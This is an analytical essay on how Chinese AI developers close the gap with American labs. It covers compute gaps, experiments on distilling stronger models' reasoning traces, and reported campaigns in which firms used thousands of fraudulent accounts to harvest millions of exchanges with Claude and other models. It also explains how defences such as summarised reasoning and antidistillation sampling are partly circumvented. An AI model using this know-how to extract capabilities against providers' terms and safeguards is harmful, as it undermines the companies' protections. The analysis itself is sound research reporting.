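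Original research is unlikely to make up for a shortage of compute. The shortage does push Chinese developers toward designs that use less of it. In testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan mentions DeepSeek's sparse attention, which the Chinese company Z.ai has adopted, and a Moonshot design that handles up to a million tokens with far less memory. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more of it can test more ideas. They can also attract researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, and Wang notes in Freedom Frequency that access to compute helps draw Chinese researchers to America.

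Copying methods helps followers, but leaders read their rivals' papers too, and copying is slow. A follower that understood everything about a new model on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy everything they needed. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Academics built a close imitation within seven months and with about half the compute, but it scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original.

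Distillation helps followers most, because a leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The simple bound on leakage also fails here, because a follower that trains on a leader's answers can get more from each unit of compute than the leader did. The leader used its own compute to produce those answers, so the follower gets some of what the leader learned without having its chips.

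### The lag that a tenfold gap would produce

If compute matters so much, it may seem odd that Chinese models are only months behind. But when progress is fast, a tenfold gap amounts to only months. If both sides have the same know-how, the lag is simply the time that effective compute takes to grow tenfold. Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Mertens and colleagues' two estimates of shared progress, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, then give the following:

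| Basis for the know-how estimate | Gain from know-how per year | Lag from a tenfold compute gap | Know-how's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 3.5-fold | 10 months | 47% |
| 61 larger models from major developers | 11-fold | 7 months | 63% |
| Small-model experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 13 months | 34% |

Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and some estimates for 2026 are nearer four, so followers seem somewhat closer than they would be if know-how were equal. To trail by only four months, they would have to make up a factor of three to five. Distillation could supply that much if Epoch AI's guess is right, and smuggled chips could if the real compute gap is much less than tenfold. The predicted lag would also be shorter if progress has sped up since the period these estimates cover.

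The last column gives a rough upper limit on leakage. If a follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, all know-how combined accounts for between a third and two thirds of the follower's progress, and only part of that know-how comes from the leader. Gan's estimate of 80% is above that range. The limit would be higher for a follower whose chip supply grew slowly, and probably higher for 2026 models, because these estimates exclude gains from reinforcement learning. The new rule on rented chips may provide a better test. If it slows the growth of Chinese compute and the lag still doesn't lengthen over the next year or two, Chinese developers must be getting more of their progress from know-how than estimated here.

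## Experiments on training with a stronger model's outputs

Chinese models are somewhat closer to the frontier than a tenfold shortage of compute would predict, and distillation is one possible reason. Researchers can test distillation more easily than the other channels because they need only a small model to train (the student), access to a stronger one (the teacher) and a few chips. The student improved enormously in some of these experiments and got worse in others.

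### How distillation works

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual way to distill reasoning:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The teacher solves each problem and writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a trace.
3. The developer throws away every response with a wrong final answer.
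4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the rest, which makes the student more likely to produce similar text.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to minimize

loss = −Σ log P(trace and answer | prompt)

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's text, and the sum runs over all the examples the developer kept. Nothing in this procedure requires the teacher's weights or its owner's consent.

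A stronger model can also help train a student model without being imitated. CNAS describes developers using one to remove duplicates, errors and junk from training data, and to grade a student's answers during reinforcement learning. Almost any model can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a student has moved an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact. Hiding the stronger model's reasoning gives little protection against this use, because a grade is useful without an explanation.

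The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeffrey Dean trained students to match a teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. A student that trains on the teacher's text sees only "Canberra", but with the 2015 method it also learns how the teacher ranks the alternatives. At each position, training minimizes

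loss = −Σ P_teacher(token) × log P_student(token)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Rivals can rarely do this to a closed model. Its owner usually hides the probabilities, and different models often divide text into different tokens, so the two lists don't match up.

Someone who stole the weights could read the model's output probabilities and would have all its skills, including those nobody thought to ask about. A developer that distills doesn't have to break into a rival's systems, but it needs a capable base model of its own and gets only what its prompts bring out.

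### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results were discouraging for imitators. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

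The student models had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss that a confident, well-organized answer was wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The next table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

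| Training data from ChatGPT | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help far more than further imitation, and that companies with a large lead in base models had the least to fear from copying.

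Later students trained on long reasoning traces. The answer to a hard problem reveals little about how to find it, but a trace shows the steps, including checks and corrections, which the student can try on other problems. Base models also became much better, and training sets grew. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to train R1's students, some 27 times the largest amount in the 2023 experiments. The later work also concentrated on mathematics and code rather than facts. Given these other changes, reasoning traces probably explain only part of the improvement in results.

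### R1's students

DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. The students in this table started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
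| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student's AIME score was 91% of R1's, while the smallest student's was only 36%. Even the smallest did well on MATH, an older and easier set of competition problems, but its score on graduate-level science questions was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

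*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek's model descriptions, these students were trained by ordinary fine-tuning on samples from R1. Epoch AI states that they learned from R1's full probabilities, which appears to be a mistake. A rival could also buy samples from a closed model, so the results are more relevant to leakage than if the method had needed probabilities.

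DeepSeek also checked whether a small model could have learned as much without a teacher. It put the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, much as it had trained R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the result with R1's student of the same size:

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
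| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests an explanation. Models got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, reinforcement learning made models more reliable at problems their base models could already solve occasionally, but did not enable them to solve new ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had, apparently because it had learned ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

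Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning probably shrinks as the base model gets better. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek's much larger V3 and reached 77.9% on AIME by reinforcement learning alone, more than the 32-billion-parameter student reached after training on R1's outputs. A company with a strong base model may therefore use a rival's outputs mainly to save time and compute. Distillation may be the only way to reach the same level from a weak base model.

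### Commercial teachers and a small student

R1's weights were public, but in *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also used closed commercial models as teachers: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
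|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on traces raised the student's score on GSM8K by about 50 percentage points more than training on bare answers did, but by only 1 to 5 points more on MATH. The training set may have been too small for MATH's harder problems. Allouah and colleagues used about 5,000 training problems for each test. R1's smallest student, which has half as many parameters as theirs, scored 84% on MATH after training on roughly 160 times as many examples.

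The student hardly needed the famous teachers. In the same paper's main experiments, it reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH by learning from a 7-billion-parameter open model that had itself been trained on R1's outputs. For a student this small, its own limits matter more than the teacher's strength. The table is good evidence that small models learn a lot from worked solutions, but it is little help in judging how much a company that already has strong models would gain from access to GPT or Claude.

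American developers often show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Allouah and colleagues found that student models learned less from summaries than from full traces, but generally more than from answers alone, so summaries make copying less effective but don't prevent it.

Other defences change the teacher's text to make it less useful for training. One of them, antidistillation sampling, cut the student's score on GSM8K from 57% to 34%. But the score recovered to 52% when the student's training gave more weight to the most useful examples. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and nearly tripled the time it needed to generate answers. A company would have to give all its customers these slower, less accurate answers, or find out which of them were distilling.

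### When a stronger teacher makes the student worse

Most of the experiments so far started with student models that had much room to improve. Kajitsuka and colleagues instead studied Qwen models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and that could reason fairly well. They fine-tuned these models on reasoning traces for MATH problems and compared each model's scores before and after, which previous studies had not done. Most of the models scored lower on five mathematics tests after the fine-tuning. They may have lost some of their earlier abilities, or the new traces may have been worse than Alibaba's training data.

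Distillation usually did help on 15 other reasoning tasks, which the researchers chose because the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. They used these tasks to study the "capacity gap", the idea that a small student learns badly from a teacher far above its level. When they compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, they saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked, but when they compared a teacher that wrote short traces with one that wrote long ones, they saw signs in only 2 of 10.

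When one teacher was much better at a task, its students usually did at least as well as the other teacher's, mostly because it solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples. The counts are rough because the test sets had only about 100 questions per task and most results come from a single training run.

Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, found a more dramatic failure with a different method. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher rates every token by how probable it would have considered that choice. Ma trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with three teachers and tested them on 172 programming problems, with scores from 0 to 100:

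| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 7.1 |
| Improved version of the student | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 35.0 | 3.2 |

The student learned best from a copy of itself that Ma had improved through reinforcement learning. The two teachers that were more than twice as good at programming roughly halved the student's score. Their ratings, measured in log probability, differed from the student's own about six times as much as the improved copy's did. In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter student also did better when taught by an improved version of itself, rising from 47.4% to 55.2%, but it reached only 48.2% when taught by a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 77.4%.

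It is unclear how general this is. When Ma used the improved 9-billion-parameter model to teach a slightly different student, the student's average score did not improve. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which rivals can't normally get from a closed model.

Ma's trials with ordinary fine-tuning are closer to what a rival could do. Training on 1,704 successful solutions from Moonshot's Kimi K3 lowered the student's score from 7.1 to 0.3. The student imitated K3's terse planning, but only 22% of its programs compiled. Training on 1,110 solutions from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next left its average almost unchanged at 6.9 but raised its best score in five attempts from 15.1 to 20.2.

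Compared with any of these students, the model of a Chinese company a few months behind the frontier should be able to follow an American model's reasoning more easily, but it also has less to learn from it. The company can choose prompts from the areas where its own model does badly, which is where Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation helps. CNAS similarly notes that a developer can target particular skills through what it asks the stronger model and how often.

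### The estimate of a several-fold compute saving

Based on three comparisons, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that a follower would need several times as much compute without distillation. On GPQA, Qwen models trained on R1's outputs matched models that had used several times as much pre-training compute, and on MATH the difference was hundreds of times or more. Epoch AI distrusts such a large gap between the two tests and suspects that the saving on MATH reflects how narrow that test is.

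It therefore also looks for models that kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. The last comparison is with OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

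These comparisons measure different things. Training a model of a given size on a sixth of the tokens takes a sixth of the compute. A smaller model reduces compute in proportion to its size only if it trains on as many tokens as the larger one would have. OpenAI can also use its teacher models' full probabilities, so a rival with only the text those models produce might save less compute.

Ma's experiment is further evidence that copying can take little compute. Creating the improved version of the student model took an estimated 1,243 chip-hours. Ma then transferred most of the improvement back to the original model in about 57 chip-hours, or 22 times fewer. With a similar number of training tokens, reinforcement learning brought the model to 10.2 points, compared with 14.0 through distillation. But the compute saving applies to one stage of training, with an ideally matched teacher.

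A several-fold saving in compute would largely explain how closely Chinese models follow the frontier. The estimates in the previous section imply that effective compute at the frontier grows roughly 14- to 45-fold a year. At those rates, a threefold saving equals three and a half to five months of progress, and a fivefold saving equals five to seven. Chinese models trail by about four to seven months on average, so their lag might be almost twice as long without distillation.

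Distillation would gain Chinese companies fewer months if they could buy replacement data, but CNAS thinks this would be hard in China, where the industry that sells such data and practice problems is less developed than in the United States.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The students' average scores were generally lower than their teachers'. R1's students all scored lower than R1, and the student in *The Distillation Game* reached 57% on GSM8K, while its open teacher scored 87%. Ma's programming students recovered 85% of their teacher's improvement on average, and the mathematics students recovered 82%. When Ma counted only the best of five attempts, the programming students did slightly better than their teacher, with 21.9 to 22.7 points against 21.7, but the difference is too small to mean much.

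A student model trained only to imitate a teacher is unlikely to outperform it, and Gudibande and colleagues considered the teacher's ability a rough upper limit. A developer can get around this limit by keeping only the teacher's correct solutions, which might make the student more reliable than the teacher, or by combining teachers with different strengths. Using a stronger model to grade answers sets a looser limit, because recognizing a good solution is often easier than finding one.

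The developer can also continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. For DeepScaleR, the improved mathematics model in Ma's experiment, developers started from R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and raised its score on Ma's tests from 47.4% to 57.0%, still far below the larger students' scores. The gain came from their own training rather than from distillation.

*DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that moving past current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, but adds that a company that has caught up can more easily take the lead with a discovery of its own. The experiments therefore fit the assumption in Gan's model that copying can let a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

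### The missing experiment at frontier scale

None of these experiments measures how much a frontier-scale Chinese model gains from training on American models' outputs. The largest student model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's V3 from 2024, and most of the tests are mathematics or programming problems with answers a computer can check. The tests hardly cover the work that companies now care about, such as agents that spend hours on a software project.

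Nobody has published the direct test that CNAS describes, which is to train a large model once with distilled data and once without. Researchers would need the Chinese developer's model and data, as well as records of the distilled answers, which are spread across the American companies and cloud services that supplied them. The cost of a training run of the necessary size is also rising, and Epoch AI projects that it will exceed $1 billion by 2027.

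Even a successful experiment's results might soon be out of date. Distillation began with training on reasoning traces and now also includes using the stronger model to write training problems, clean data and grade solutions. CNAS expects the benefit of a stronger grader to differ between solutions that take 10,000 tokens and those that take 10 million.

Comparing how finished models behave is cheaper than running training experiments, but it measures how similar the models are, not how much one gained from another. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether two models make the same optional choices when they use software tools, such as looking up a reservation again before canceling it. In a controlled test, distillation made a student's habits more like its teacher's and less like those of an unrelated model. Among models not made by Anthropic, the thinking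 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 82.7%. Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 scored 83.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.1%. This similarity may suggest that one model learned from another, but a student can pick up habits without becoming much more capable, as the imitators of ChatGPT did in 2023.

A cheaper version of the direct test looks possible. Some Chinese developers publish the weights of their base models, so a well-funded laboratory could start from one of these models and repeat only the later stages of training, with and without a frontier model's answers and grades. This would understate the total effect of training on other models' outputs, because it would miss whatever the base model had absorbed from their text during pre-training. Chinese companies that pay for large numbers of queries have probably run small comparisons of this kind to decide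 whether the expense is worthwhile, but they have little reason to publish the results.

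## Reports of large-scale distillation from American models

Evidence about large-scale distillation comes mostly from American companies, which can see the queries sent to their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described distillation attempts. The US government made its own accusations in April and September.

### What the companies saw

In the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

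| Company | Exchanges | Share | What it sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | Programming by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 20.5% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, replies on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies mainly through network addresses and the data attached to each request. Anthropic says it traced some of that data to specific DeepSeek researchers and to senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's queries matched the company's public product plans. In some cases, other American companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic has high confidence in all three attributions but has not published the records outsiders would need to check them.

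Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American labs (Taipei Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg story). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1.

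Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign in real time and protected the model's full reasoning. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without singling out China. Toner went further, telling senators that Chinese firms were behind the attempts at all three American companies. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment that casts the company as "the victim and the hero", a caution that also applies to the other two accusers.

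*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is 1.7 times as many as in the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner. Only selected users had access to Mythos Preview at the time, so the operators were presumably querying weaker Claude models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

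### Washington's accusations and Beijing's replies

AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum on 23 April accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. The State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. According to TechRadar, the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

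Kratsios wrote that foreign developers cannot reproduce the American models' full capabilities through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he warned that they could still release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If he is right, American companies keep more of their advances than the lags on public tests suggest, though they may still lose customers to cheaper products.

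The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went much further in a joint advisory on 8 September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their conclusion that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

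The agencies listed the models each company had allegedly used. The list for DeepSeek has twelve: four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok 4. The list for Moonshot has eighteen, including Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

These lists are evidence of which models the companies queried. They are much weaker evidence that distillation is the core of any company's strategy, because judging that would require knowing what else the companies did and how much each part helped. CyberScoop reports that DeepSeek used the twelve models on its list to generate training data for R1 and another model, but xAI released one of the twelve, Grok 4, in July 2025, six months after R1 came out, so at least that entry must concern later work.

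The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. Paying for the queries would add little to that figure. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, 6 billion tokens would cost $120,000. Any large saving would come from not having to repeat the research and computing that OpenAI and others had already paid for.

The agencies' only statement about the Chinese government's role was that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusations and said they were meant to hurt China's AI progress. None of the six companies commented. The embassy had earlier denied similar accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property.

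Chinese officials gave a fuller answer in private talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

### What Chinese documents show

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence does not depend on the accusers, since Chinese researchers describe in their own words what they did with American models:

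| Date | Researchers | American model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | o1, GPT-4o mini | About 5,000 of o1's answers, expanded by translation into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese |
| February 2026 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan | GPT-4o | Plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, for training a smaller model |

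A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. A Chinese team pays once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, keeps it, and can train any number of models on it. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distill American models.

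The documents show that the practice is widespread and fairly open. But the three projects in the table are small or focus on small models, and researchers who publish their methods are probably not the ones running thousands of fraudulent accounts. The documents therefore provide little evidence of how much output from American models went into Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

### From exchanges to tokens

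Anthropic counted exchanges, which can be a single word or a long program. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo 3 model at the Allen Institute for AI, converts them into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per response. Moonshot and MiniMax together made 16.4 million exchanges:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

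16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to 150 to 400 billion. CNAS compares his range with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that even a third of the total would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's data, which is roughly one order of magnitude. The companies also did not share the traffic equally. The next table applies Lambert's assumption to each of them, and to the later accusation against Alibaba:

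| Company | Billions of tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 | 20 to 51 |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 | 5 to 13 |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 288 to 720 | 45 to 113 |

All these figures depend on the assumed length of a response. An agent often works in short steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and a grade may take only a few words. If responses averaged 1,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 16 billion tokens, less than three times R1's data. They would also have discarded some of it as wrong or repetitive. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, and the companies allegedly used many other models.

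Even the low figure is enough to matter for fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. But the amounts are small compared with pre-training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 410 billion is less than 3% of that.

### From volume to benefit

CNAS argues that firms would hardly go to such trouble for nothing. That is fair, but it shows only that they expected Claude's answers to be worth more than their price, which is low compared with the cost of the research behind them. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, MiniMax's share would have cost $2.6 million to $6.5 million. A serious developer might pay that for a modest improvement or for data that saved it several months, and the spending is equally consistent with both.

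CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". One remark doesn't show how large that reliance is, though many Chinese engineers may well share his view. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also judges that several other factors are at least as important.

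DeepSeek is evidence against judging how much a lab gained from distillation by the number of exchanges. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI website, points out that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's best. Lawfare quotes DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months, which is no longer than the typical lag for Chinese models. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4 and guessed that a small team had made them without much of the company knowing.

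But the comparison covers only Claude. DeepSeek may have relied more on the other American models on the agencies' list, and its 150,000 exchanges with Claude were unusually well targeted, since it used some of them to have Claude grade answers. Sokhansanj concludes that nobody knows how much distillation contributes, and he wants CAISI to find out before Congress creates new property rights in models' outputs. He also objects to calling distillation theft of a model, because the distiller never gets the weights or the source code.

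Lambert has a more technical reason for doubting a large effect. In *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3 came out, he explains that a stronger model's answers are most useful early in post-training, when they give the student model a first idea of how to approach a kind of problem. They can help a great deal when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. A long stretch of reinforcement learning follows, in which the student must produce its own attempts. Producing them takes most of the computing, and another model cannot do it for the student. Lambert thinks using a model like Fable 5 to grade all those attempts would be too expensive and would not help much.

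He therefore thinks the share of a model's performance that comes from distillation has shrunk as reinforcement learning has grown. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits Ma's experiments. Developers of open models have had trouble improving their training recipes by switching to stronger teachers.

This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's guess that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would save it months. The two estimates may differ partly because they answer different questions. Epoch AI asked what a follower would lose without any distillation. A Chinese company that lost access only to Claude and GPT would lose less, because it could still learn from their older answers and from other Chinese models.

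Most of the people making these judgments also have a stake in them. Anthropic has long supported export controls and uses its findings to argue for them. It writes that rapid Chinese progress does not prove that the controls fail, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its commercial interest is mixed. Blaming fraud makes a rival's success look less impressive, but telling investors that rivals can copy the product is bad publicity. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connects the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's plan to sell shares and with doubts about whether a lead at the frontier is defensible. Lambert's own work on open models depends on training with other models' outputs, and he worries that new rules would hurt American academics and small companies.

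### Distillation between American companies

Musk described distillation as normal when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether that was a yes, he said "partly". Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which quotes the exchange, calls xAI probably the largest company willing to distill its competitors' models.

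American developers also distill from other models, including Chinese ones. Lambert writes that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Allen Institute trained its Olmo models on outputs from both open and closed models. Open-weight developers usually permit distillation. The terms for Claude and GPT generally forbid using them to build competing models, but American companies had rarely enforced those terms before the accusations against Chinese companies.

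An American company that races to beat another American company therefore runs the same risk of having its models distilled, and its rival does not need fraudulent accounts to do it. But distillation does not guarantee that the rival will catch up. xAI had access to OpenAI's models and one of the world's largest collections of chips, and it is still not among the three leaders.

### How soon a new model helps its rivals

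The worry about racing depends on whether followers gain from the leader's newest advances or only from models already on sale. MiniMax's behavior suggests that the newest advances matter, since it would have had little reason to redirect its traffic to the new Claude within a day if the previous one had been just as useful. MiniMax was still training its own model, so some of the new Claude's abilities could have reached a MiniMax product within weeks. The Shanghai researchers were nearly as quick, publishing their work using o1's answers about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

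Kimi K3 may be a third example, but this is disputed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days later. Moonshot could not have queried Fable 5 for part of that time. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled access to it worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The three agencies nevertheless include Fable 5 among the models Moonshot distilled for its Kimi models, and Kratsios has made a similar accusation. Lambert and the agencies could both be right if Moonshot collected some answers but had too little time to benefit much from them. A few weeks is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning but not for a new pre-training run.

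Access to a new model thus seems to give rivals part of its gains within weeks, but probably only a small part at first. More than half of MiniMax's traffic did not move to the new model. The Meituan project's February 2026 paper used GPT-4o, which was then 21 months old. Such work would have gone ahead even if American companies had stopped improving their models in 2025, at least until the student models had learned what they could from the older ones.

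The long lists of models also matter for a company deciding whether to slow down alone. Moonshot allegedly drew on eighteen American models, so it could replace any of them quite easily. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 by three months, Moonshot would have lost only what it could learn from Fable 5 but not from GPT-5.5. If all the leading companies slowed down, followers would lose much more.

Companies could also reduce distillation without slowing their research by keeping their best models off the open market. Lambert expects no leading lab to stop selling API access to its models, because too many customers want it. Interconnect, a newsletter by the investor Kevin Xu, predicts that losing distillation would set China back only temporarily, because it would develop its own training data industry, and that China's independent labs would be hurt most.

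Xu has also suggested, in a remark that Lambert quotes, that the leaders may be better off if they do not block distillation. Companies that depend on it to stay close never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and cutting them off might force them to learn. In Gan's model, this would lower the leakage rate but speed up the followers' own research. American companies would gain a longer lead at first, but later face rivals better able to overtake them.

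## Theft, staff moves and published research

Through theft, staff moves and published research, rivals can learn things they could never learn by querying a model. These routes are less well documented than distillation, because victims of theft often keep quiet and nobody records what researchers remember when they move to a new employer.

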